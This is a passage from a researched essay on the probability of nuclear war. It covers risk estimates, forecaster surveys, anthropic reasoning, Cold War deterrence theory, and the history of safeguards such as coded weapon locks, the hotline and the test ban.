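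The lower bound depends on how dangerous a crisis like Cuba is, and the participants disagreed about that. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, quoted the president as putting the odds of war between one in three and even. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the nuclear risk at one in a hundred, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said they had not thought there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange. The world would almost certainly not survive 15 such crises if the risk in each were one in three, but would have an 86% chance if it were one in a hundred. With one crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's odds give a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.8%, and Bundy's give 0.015%. Kennedy may have meant any war with the Soviet Union, not only a nuclear one, which would explain part of the gap.

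In a 2008 paper, Hellman put the chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear use between 1% and 50%, choosing cautious figures so as not to appear alarmist. He now prefers to be as accurate as possible and to ask experts for a full range of values with a probability for each. He also suggests estimating only how often major crises occur, since at least one has happened. That estimate would be easier to defend, but it would leave out the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use, which Kennedy and Bundy disagreed about.

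### Models of how a war could start

Hellman's estimate covers every route to a major war. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled one of them in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch their missiles. They used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They treated false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random but at a steady average rate.

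The model's estimate depends on how often serious false alarms occur, how often the two countries are in a crisis, and how likely leaders are to launch if a false alarm reaches them during a crisis. With invented figures of two serious false alarms a year, a crisis 1% of the time, and a 5% chance of launch, the yearly risk is 2 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.1%. A 50% chance of launch would make the yearly risk 1%, and a 0.5% chance would make it 0.01%. Records can be used to estimate how often false alarms occur, but not how likely leaders are to launch, because no false alarm that looked convincingly like an all-out attack is known to have reached an American or Soviet leader during a crisis.

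In a supplement, Barrett and colleagues note that little public data exists on how often American officers held conferences to assess warnings, or on the Soviet and Russian equivalents. The figures they cite include American counts from 1977 to 1983.

A model like this can still help people compare remedies even when its total is unreliable. The three researchers tested two, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where they worked. Submarines could stay further from the other side's coast, which would give leaders longer to tell a real attack from a false alarm, or both countries could lower their alert levels for part of the time. Both remedies reduced the risk in the model. The institute cautions against recommending either before checking its effect on other risks, including deliberate attack. A measure that makes accidental war less likely might weaken deterrence.

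Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover every route to nuclear war. They described 14 scenarios, which differ, for instance, in whether they start with a conventional war or a false alarm, and collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. They offered this as a first step towards estimating the probability and did not calculate a total. This was reasonable, because most of the scenarios would need a figure like the one for leaders' reactions.

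### Whether such numbers are worth having

Forecasters with excellent records can disagree enormously about nuclear risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight such forecasters who, in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from about one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion. Part of the spread comes from the question, which combines several uncertain steps, so small disagreements about each step multiply. But the range would have been little help to someone deciding whether to leave London. Scouras adds that people are bad at judging how uncertain their own estimates are, so the ranges that experts attach to their numbers may also be too narrow.

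Hellman replies that a rough estimate is enough for some decisions, because it can distinguish a very small risk from a large one. A yearly risk of one in a hundred million is about the same as the risk of an asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity, and people could accept it. At a yearly risk of 1%, a newborn would have a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war over a lifetime of about 85 years.

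Describing probabilities in words also causes misunderstandings. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American military chiefs put its chance of success at 30% but described it to Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. A 2018 survey found that readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) give both examples in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the largest attempt so far to collect experts' estimates of nuclear risk. They accept that a number can suggest more certainty than anyone has, but think that people who argue in words disagree just as much and notice it less.

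### What forecasters expect by 2045

In a study reported by Williams and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The superforecasters were people who had predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier forecasting contests. The participants answered two surveys a month apart. The median participant spent nine hours on them and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

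The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public. Spread evenly over about twenty years, the experts' figure is roughly 0.25% a year, a quarter of Hellman's central estimate. The two are not directly comparable, because Hellman was estimating the chance of a major nuclear war, while the survey's question was about an event defined by a minimum number of deaths.

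The participants also said how particular events would change their forecasts:

- A violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert gave this a 5% chance.
- A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk. The median expert gave it a 25% chance by 2030.
- If Iran acquired nuclear weapons, the risk would rise by half. The median expert gave that a 25% chance by 2030.

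The median participant thought that an accidental nuclear explosion would not change the forecast, although lists of near misses include many accidents.

Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The survey also predates the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. An article that Harvard Kennedy School presented at a later event also gives a 5% median for experts, but it appears to use the same survey and so adds no independent support.

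The next table lists these forecasts alongside earlier ones that Williams and colleagues collected. The yearly figures for 2024 assume a period of twenty years.

| Who and when | Event | Median forecast | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
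| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons cut the human population by a tenth by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The yearly figures differ by a factor of more than forty, partly because they describe different events. The 2005 forecast covers any nuclear attack, even one with a single bomb, while the 2022 forecasts cover only events that kill hundreds of millions of people. The ten years after the 2005 forecast passed without a nuclear attack, which was the more likely outcome even by the experts' own estimate.

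The 81 years without nuclear war are only weak evidence about which group is right. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long is 82% at the experts' rate of 0.25% a year and 96% at the superforecasters' rate of 0.05%, so the record favours the superforecasters by only about 1.2 to 1. Experts may overrate the danger because they spend their careers on it. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were soon settled, and skill at those may not carry over to a rare event decades away.

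### The anthropic shadow

Some people reject this kind of inference altogether. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to estimate the risk, so survivors would see a peaceful record however dangerous the period had been. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) works out the mathematics of this idea, mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions.

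Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some past period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among the possible histories in which people survive, the share with a catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that share is one in eleven. People who estimated P from how often catastrophes appear in these histories would get 9%, which is 5.5 times too low. There is no error if Q is 100%, but the factor by which they underestimate P grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore conclude that historical records give no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

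The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this leaves out part of the evidence. Survivors are likely to see fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, but long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel out.

For example, suppose that life has lasted for 22 periods with two eruptions, and that each eruption had a 90% chance of ending all life. In a dangerous world, eruptions occur in half of all periods, and in a mild one, in one period out of eleven. Among worlds where life has survived, two eruptions in 22 periods are about 15 times as likely in the dangerous world, and this is the effect of the shadow. But surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely in the mild world. Combining these ratios, the evidence favours the mild world by about 5,000 to 1, exactly as it would if eruptions never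 killed anyone.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches Earth from safety. Unlike the people there, she could have seen life on Earth end. But she has the same evidence about eruptions as they do, and he sees no reason why she should reach a different conclusion. He grants that his argument depends on the disputed question of when people should match their beliefs to known chances if those chances also affect how many people exist.

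*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, an online essay, applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. It compares a world in which the Cold War had a 99% chance of causing extinction with one in which the chance was 10%, and treats the two as equally likely at the start. Since the Cold War ended without extinction, the essay calculates odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the safer world. The result is the same under both main theories of how people should reason from their own existence. Under one, people reason as if they were a random person in their universe, and the other gives extra weight to universes with more people.

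This dispute matters much less for nuclear war than it seems to. The shadow is large only when a catastrophe would leave few or no observers, and nuclear war looks unlikely to cause human extinction directly. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of a war over 81 years is 56%. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving such a war, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues would give an error of only a factor of 1.05. Most people looking back on 81 such years would then find a nuclear war in their history, but people alive in 2026 do not. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence of a lower yearly risk, even on the view that Thomas rejects.

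### A single history

A 1% chance of nuclear war next year is hard to interpret because next year will happen only once, a difficulty philosophers call the single-case problem. A coin's chance of heads describes how often heads comes up in many tosses, but the chance of war in a single year has to describe either how strongly someone should expect a war or how often one would happen in many similar years. The second meaning requires deciding which years are similar. It is defensible to choose all years since 1945, only those since 1991, or only those with a serious crisis, and these choices give different answers.

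Another 81 years without nuclear war would lower the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk only from 3.6% to about 1.8%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such years. A war next year wouldn't rule out a yearly risk of 0.1%, because even at that rate there was about an 8% chance of a war by now. If no such catastrophe happens by 2045, that will only slightly favour the superforecasters' forecast of 1% over the experts' 5%, because the two forecasts imply a 99% and a 95% chance of that outcome.

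## Deterrence: how it was meant to prevent war, and the risk it requires

In the late 1950s, after only about a decade of nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, American strategists had no war between nuclear-armed states to learn from, so they worked out by reasoning how to prevent one. Many worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose main client was the US Air Force. They imagined how a war might begin, calculated what each side would gain by starting it, and recommended forces that would remove that gain. If management prevented nuclear war, as the reassuring argument claims, deterrence was probably the largest part of that management.

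### Why deterrence is not automatic

Most Western commentators at the time thought the hydrogen bomb had already made general war close to impossible. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads on missiles and the Americans had ten bombs on ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, the chance of one surviving an attack by the ten thousand warheads was about one in a million.

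What deters an attacker is therefore the force that would be left after the attack. Wohlstetter thought that people who wanted to match Soviet bombers and missiles had missed this. He listed six hurdles that a retaliating force has to clear:

1. It must operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost, including the cost of accidents and false alarms.
2. It must survive the attack.
3. Its leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order through.
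4. Its weapons must have enough fuel to reach enemy territory.
5. They must get past the enemy's fighters and missiles.
6. They must destroy their targets even if the enemy has built shelters or evacuated its cities.

A weapon with a 70% chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles would succeed only about 17% of the time. No weapon of the period was good at clearing all five. Orders might not reach submarines, for example, and their small warheads would do badly against shelters. By Wohlstetter's figures, five half-megaton warheads might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but it would take about 60 warheads if the people had strong shelters.

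He also argued that fear of retaliation would not always be enough. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders faced a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, or expected an American attack, they might think that striking first was less risky than waiting. So the earlier condition for deterrence, that p × R exceeds G, is incomplete because it leaves out what an attacker might lose by waiting.

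Wohlstetter applied this to the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was about to station in Europe. He argued that they would be too exposed to survive a Soviet attack but could be used in an American one, so they were more likely to provoke a war than to deter one. The United States put Jupiters in Italy and Turkey anyway, and later secretly promised to remove those in Turkey as part of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

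His test for a deterrent force was right, but he was too pessimistic about the Soviet threat. He warned that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at some points in the 1960s. In 1961, however, American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. Readers could also take his test as a reason to build more of everything. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on his paper, concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming", though by his reasoning even a large force deters nobody if it can't survive an attack.

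### Mutual assured destruction

In the 1960s both superpowers acquired forces that could pass Wohlstetter's test, mainly submarines and missiles in underground silos. Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, set a standard of "assured destruction", which meant that after a Soviet first strike, American forces should still be able to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. In 1969 a critic, Donald Brennan, added the word "mutual" so that the initials would spell MAD.

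Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side can destroy the other however the war starts. Under this condition, defences look dangerous. A missile shield that could never stop a full attack might still stop the few weapons that survived a first strike, so a country that builds one may seem to be preparing to strike first.

Weiner criticizes deterrence but sees one advantage in MAD. The threatened damage is so great that it hardly matters if each side misjudges what the other values. Later American doctrines called for limited strikes that would hurt an enemy enough to stop it without provoking it to escalate. Those doctrines require a much more exact understanding of the enemy, and she doubts that anyone has it.

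### When striking first pays

Even two governments that would both prefer peace may have a reason to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling, who also worked at RAND, compared them to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could be trapped in this way, and Schelling (1980) gives the full analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book that first appeared in 1960. These are the payoffs to one side in his example:

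| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | −0.5 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides and is worth 1 to each, while a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker. Being attacked while waiting is worth −0.5, and attacking when the other side is also about to attack is worth 0. If q is the chance that the other side is about to attack, waiting is worth 1 − 1.5q on average and attacking is worth 0.5 − 0.5q. Attacking is therefore better when q is above one half.

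The threshold depends on how much surprise matters. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth h and suffering one is worth −h. Attacking is then the better choice when q, the probability that the other side is about to attack, is greater than 1 − h. If h is 0.9, because whoever shoots first destroys nearly all the other's missiles, any suspicion above 10% is enough. If h is 0.1, because most missiles would survive, a government should wait unless it is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. This is the calculation behind crisis stability. Silo missiles with many warheads are destabilising because they raise h.

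In Schelling's model, both sides do best to wait even when each has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. Once that chance passes a threshold, both attack at once. Schelling had expected a gradual spiral, in which each side's small fear adds to the other's until both attack. If real crises work like his model, a long calm is little evidence of how close the threshold is.

The model also implies that a government can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise its rival, or even by improving the rival's warning system. Suppose one side thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will attack. By the table, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so it attacks, and the other side, foreseeing this, attacks too. If the first side could not achieve surprise, attacking would be worth 0 whatever the other did. It would wait, the other side would have no reason to fear it,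 and both would do better. Schelling compared this to business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Secure retaliation on both sides deters attacks on either homeland, but American leaders also wanted to deter attacks on West Berlin and other places far from home. Soviet leaders had reason to doubt that the United States would destroy the Soviet Union over West Berlin, because Soviet retaliation would destroy the United States.

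Schelling argued that a government can credibly threaten a risk of war even when nobody would believe a threat of certain war. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the companion won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, the threat becomes serious, because the boat may tip over without his choosing it.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose that each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and that a disputed city is worth 10 to the defender and 4 to the challenger. Starting a war to save the city would make no sense. But a crisis with a 0.5% chance of ending in nuclear war carries an expected loss of only 5 for each side. The defender is willing to run that risk and the challenger isn't, so the challenger backs down. This tactic, in which the side willing to bear more risk prevails, is known as brinkmanship.

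The risk has to be small, or the threat is likely to destroy what it was meant to protect. Schelling imagined a box with a roulette wheel that would spin every day until the enemy complied, and would start a total war if the wrong number came up. If the chance of war were 1% a day and the enemy took ten days to comply, war would start about 10% of the time. At 20% a day, it would start about 89% of the time.

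Schelling read much of the Cold War in this way. American troops in Europe were too few to be sure of stopping a Soviet invasion, but fighting them would start a process that neither side could fully control. He called them a series of trip wires, each with its own chance of setting off a general war. The danger would deter Soviet leaders if they noticed it, even if nobody in Washington had intended it.

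On this account, deterrence depends on some danger of war. If both governments knew that both had perfect control of their forces, each could make small gains at the other's expense without fear, because neither would choose a war that would destroy it. Schelling still wanted the chance of accidental war to be as low as possible in general. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), he complained that analysts had left the subject to novelists, who had at least been more explicit about how such a war might start.

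This makes it harder to say whether management or luck prevented nuclear war. The events of 27 October 1962 look like failures of control, but fear of losing control may have persuaded Kennedy and Khrushchev to settle the next day. If so, the danger helped them avoid war. But the danger was real, and in Schelling's view people who survive such a risk have no more reason to think it was small than someone who survives one round of Russian roulette.

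Some theorists doubt that chance can work like this while leaders are still in charge. Robert Powell objected that if leaders control escalation and are rational, limited attacks will stay limited, so there is nothing to leave to chance. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, the political scientists Pauly and McDermott reply that an accident doesn't launch missiles by itself. When a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, Kennedy still had to decide how to respond. The risk was that an angry or humiliated leader would choose badly, which leaders can fear in each other or in themselves.

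Their account fits the crises better than Schelling's roulette wheel does. It also makes brinkmanship harder to recommend, because nobody can set the chance that a rival loses their temper at a chosen level, such as 1% a day.

### What a shared risk does to ordinary war

Recent formal work suggests that nuclear risk helps deterrence in some disputes and weakens it in others. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a defender that builds conventional forces and a challenger that decides whether to try to take something from the defender. If the challenger tries, the defender can fight or give way. Neither side would start a nuclear war on purpose, but any fighting may turn nuclear by accident, and the risk grows the longer the fighting lasts.

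In the model, a war between equals is the most likely to turn nuclear because it lasts longest. If p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, the war ends conventionally at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)), where α sets the general pace of such wars, and turns nuclear at a rate n. With α at 1 and n at 0.2, an even war has a 4.8% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, compared with 1.8% for a war that one side is 90% likely to win.

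Deterrence needs two things. The challenger must expect to lose by fighting, and the defender must be willing to fight. Nuclear risk makes fighting worse for both, which helps with the first and hurts the second. When the two sides value the prize equally, bear the same costs and α is 1, the defender needs p to be at least V/C to put off the challenger and at least 1 − V/C to be willing to fight. V is the value of the prize and C the cost of fighting for one unit of time, including the nuclear risk. Suppose nuclear weapons raise C from 10 to 12:

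| Value of the prize to each side | p needed without nuclear risk | p needed with nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 67% |
| 3 | 70% | 75% |

Nuclear risk lets a defender protect a valuable prize, as Schram describes West Germany, with smaller armies. The defender needs larger armies when the prize is less valuable, because otherwise the challenger will expect it to give way. This is a problem for any government that hopes to protect distant allies cheaply with nuclear threats.

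In Schram's model, nuclear risk always makes war less likely, though partly because defenders sometimes give up the prize without a fight. When wars happen, the side that expects to win has a reason to use more force and finish quickly. He suggests this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 within days. Khrushchev later told his son that everything had happened so quickly that the Americans possibly had no time to intervene. But Schram accepts that governments have many reasons to end a revolt quickly, so Hungary only illustrates his argument.

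The result also depends on the assumption that long wars are the dangerous ones. A massive opening attack or a rushed decision might be more dangerous than a slow war, and he leaves that possibility to later work. His model excludes the Cuban crisis, where the danger arose without a conventional war.

### Always and never

Whoever controls a nuclear weapon needs it to work every time a legitimate order arrives, and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these requirements the always/never dilemma. A lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop an obedient one whose code was lost in an attack. If only the president can order retaliation, killing the president may prevent it, but if many officers can order it, one of them may do so by mistake.

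Wohlstetter saw that his own advice to keep forces on alert, disperse them and move them around made a deliberate attack less tempting but raised the risk of an accident. He thought reducing one danger didn't always have to increase the other, and gave the example of the "fail-safe" rule for bombers. On an uncertain warning the bombers took off, but they turned back unless they received a further order to attack.

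Under the opposite rule, the bombers would have continued unless someone recalled them. If 500 bombers took off on a false alarm and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the recall, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would fly on to attack. Under the fail-safe rule, the same radio faults in a real war would keep only one bomber in a thousand from its target.

This option does not exist for missiles, because nobody can call them back. Wohlstetter concluded that leaders would need much clearer evidence before firing one, would take longer to decide, and might not fire at all. If the attack is real, it could destroy missiles in their silos during that delay. Launch on warning gets the missiles out in time. In Wohlstetter's terms, it helps meet the second requirement, surviving an attack, but makes it harder to meet the first, operating in peacetime without accidents or dangerous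 false alarms.

The leader then has only minutes to decide whether a warning is true. Suppose that the system gives one convincing false alarm every ten years, that the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year, and that the sensors would almost certainly detect one. If the alarm sounds in an ordinary week, the chance that it is real is about 1%. If it sounds in a crisis, when the leader puts the chance of an attack that week at 2%, it would look about 91% likely to be real. These figures are invented, but they show how much more convincing a false alarm becomes in a crisis. When both sides have forces on alert, there is also more activity that the sensors could mistake for an attack.

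Supporters reply that an attacker who expects to hit empty silos has no reason to attack, so the policy deters even if nobody ever carries it out. This argument is reasonable for a country that relies on silos, as the Soviet Union largely did, but weaker for the United States, whose submarines could retaliate after an attack. Soviet engineers built a system, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to pass on launch orders if the leadership was dead. Pauly and McDermott note that it came closer than any other system to automatic retaliation. It may have made launching on warning less necessary, since leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths can wait. Locks and other devices eased parts of the dilemma, but none could give a leader more time to decide.

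### Did deterrence keep the peace?

If nobody wanted to attack, deterrence was not the reason for the peace, even if it would have stopped anyone who did. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought it was the main reason. In his view, leaders had often started wars because they misjudged the cost or their chance of winning, and nuclear weapons made the cost too obvious to misjudge. He thought a small nuclear force was enough to deter an attack if it could survive a first strike, and in 1981 he argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer.

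John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace. In his view, the Second World War had already shown the major powers how destructive another such war would be, the victors were fairly content with what they held, and Soviet leaders hoped to gain more from revolutions than from invasions. He compared conventional war to a jump from a fifth-floor window and nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth. The second is more frightening, but people who are at all satisfied with life won't choose either.

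Nina Tannenwald asked why the United States had not used nuclear weapons against enemies that had none, as in Vietnam, and credited a taboo, a shared sense that using them was wrong. Deterrence explains this restraint poorly, because North Vietnam could not retaliate in kind. But its Soviet and Chinese allies had nuclear weapons, and Schram suggests that American leaders avoided even small nuclear weapons there because the risk of a larger war would have required more commitment than they were willing to make. Survey experiments that Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2013 found many Americans willing to support a nuclear strike if it worked better than a conventional one, so any taboo may be stronger among officials than among voters.

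The stability–instability paradox, which goes back to the strategist Glenn Snyder in 1965, is the idea that nuclear weapons prevent large wars and by the same means encourage small ones. If both sides are sure that neither will choose nuclear war, either can start a limited fight. Pakistan's move into Kargil in 1999, a year after its nuclear tests, is the usual example. The paradox is hard to reconcile with Schelling's theory, because leaders can feel safe in a small war only if they are confident that it will stay small.

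It is hard to choose among these explanations partly because supporters of deterrence can count almost any outcome in its favour. Weiner's example is the Russian president Vladimir Putin's nuclear alert of February 2022. Some call it a success for deterrence because NATO sent no troops to Ukraine. She calls it a failure because NATO sent weapons that helped Ukraine fight. The explanations do differ in what they would lead a historian to expect:

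| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz: fear of retaliation | Leaders who wanted war and gave it up because of nuclear weapons | No change in behaviour when a rival's forces became able to survive an attack |
| Mueller: nobody wanted another major war | Equal caution before nuclear retaliation was possible, and among states without the weapons | Serious plans for conquest that leaders dropped out of fear of the bomb |
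| Tannenwald: the taboo | Officials rejecting nuclear use as wrong when it was safe and useful | Officials rejecting it only because it would not work |
| Snyder: the paradox | More small clashes between rivals after both have the weapons | Equal restraint at every level of violence |

The evidence is mixed. Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley found in 2007 that crises tended to be less violent when more of the states involved had nuclear weapons, which supports Waltz. But the states that acquired nuclear weapons were unusual to begin with, so the weapons may not be the cause. The Warsaw Pact war plans that have become public mostly begin with a NATO attack, which fits Mueller's view that Moscow had no wish to conquer Western Europe, although planners might have written them that way as a formality. Nuclear weapons also did not prevent Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain in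 1982, or Egypt and Syria from attacking Israeli-held territory in 1973, so they fall well short of deterring all attacks.

The Cuban missile crisis is the strongest single case for Waltz's argument, because Kennedy and Khrushchev plainly feared nuclear war and made concessions to avoid it. But their dispute was about nuclear missiles. Without nuclear weapons, they would have had less fear pushing them to settle, but that dispute would not have arisen.

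## Safeguards and treaties: what was learned without a war

Deterrence gave governments a reason not to start a nuclear war, but it could not prevent a bomb from exploding in a plane crash or a tired officer from believing a false alarm. People dealt with those dangers through locks, procedures and agreements. They adopted most of these after something had gone wrong, and the largest attempt to act earlier, in 1946, failed.

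### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In September 1944, before anyone had tested a nuclear bomb, two senior American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned in a memorandum that other countries could catch up within four years and that secrecy could lead to an arms race (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Their forecast was good, since the American monopoly lasted four years.

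In March 1946 a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. The group thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so no state would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed.

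Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a tougher version to a United Nations commission in June. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which the great powers could not veto. His plan would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and let the United States keep making bombs until a late stage. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: countries would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish its own violators. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

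The dispute over the order of the steps mattered more than the argument about the veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up anything. Inspection would have been a problem under any timetable. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have satisfied one side without seeming to threaten the other's existence.

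Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin was committed to having his own bomb, and many American officials thought their lead would last for years (one war plan assumed it would last until 1956). Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. The evidence on Soviet thinking is thin, and they stress that this is a single case. It is still discouraging for anyone who hopes foresight can replace experience, because the people involved understood the danger, had a plan that looked workable and had their government's official support.

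### From scares to reforms

Later reforms were much narrower, and most followed a particular scare. In the table, "documented" means officials or engineers involved tied the reform to the event. "Plausible" means the timing fits but other causes could explain the reform.

| What happened | What changed | Delay | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional warning about weapons on allied bases, 1961 | Order to fit coded locks, June 1962 | 16 months | Documented |
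| Bomber crashes, 1961–1968 | Warheads with new electrical safeguards, from 1977 | 9 to 16 years | Documented |
| Cuban crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement, June 1963 | 8 months | Documented |
| Fallout from tests, especially in 1954; Cuban crisis | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 9 years; 10 months | Documented for fallout, plausible for Cuba |
| Naval collisions, May 1967 | Incidents at Sea agreement, May 1972 | 5 years | Documented |
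| False alarms, 1979 and 1980 | Separate software testing, checks on warning messages | Months | Documented |
| War scare, 1983 | INF Treaty, December 1987 | 4 years | Plausible |

Coded locks on nuclear weapons are the best example of people learning without an accident. In the 1950s the United States kept the weapons assigned to its NATO allies in guarded stores. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which draws on declassified papers, recounts that newer weapons had to stay attached to allied aircraft on alert, so American custody could consist of only a few guards. Members of Congress visited the bases and warned the new president, Kennedy, in February 1961. According to the National Security Archive, he stopped sending such weapons until there was a plan to lock them. His officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon, or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

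The lock, called a permissive action link, was an electromechanical switch that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a numerical code. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could make weapons both safer and more ready, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. Kennedy overruled them and approved a crash programme in June 1962. Officials considered locking only the missiles in Italy and Turkey and the weapons on allied planes, but dropped the idea, perhaps because it would have singled out the allies.

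The same reform moved much more slowly for America's own long-range forces. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 officials put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main land-based missile. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later said that after the missiles got locks, Strategic Air Command set every code to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Missile submarines had no comparable lock until the late 1990s.

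Warhead safety took even longer. After the crashes at Palomares in 1966 and Thule in 1968, the Pentagon set a standard that the chance of an accident causing a nuclear explosion be below one in a million. Engineers at Sandia, the weapons laboratory, then stopped relying on a chain of ordinary switches like those that had failed at Goldsboro. They put the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that would let through only one unusual pattern of electrical signals, which a short circuit was very unlikely to produce. They also made some essential parts so fragile that fire or impact would ruin them before the barrier failed.

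The first weapon with this design entered service in 1977, but the older ones stayed in use. Sandia's engineers worried that one of these, a short-range missile carried by bombers, might explode in a fire. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying several of them burned for about three hours at an air base in North Dakota, and a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The missiles remained on alert bombers until 1990, by which time the engineers' warnings had reached Congress and the press.

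### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 a private letter from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to get from Moscow to the State Department. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his reports home by commercial telegram, which a messenger collected by bicycle. Two days later Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio, because that was the quickest way to tell Kennedy.

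The two governments agreed on a direct link on 20 June 1963, and it began working that August. It was a pair of teleprinters, since written messages gave leaders time to think and left less room for mistranslation. Before the crisis, people had suggested such a link and American diplomats had raised it at disarmament talks, but the crisis made this cheap precaution seem urgent to the two leaders who could order it. Leaders first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, when American and Soviet warships were close to each other in the Mediterranean.

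The test ban had a longer history. Fallout from the Castle Bravo test of 1954 set off protests in many countries, and negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that, with the Caribbean crisis behind them, it was time to end nuclear tests. The letter is good evidence that the crisis revived the talks, but not that they would have failed without it.

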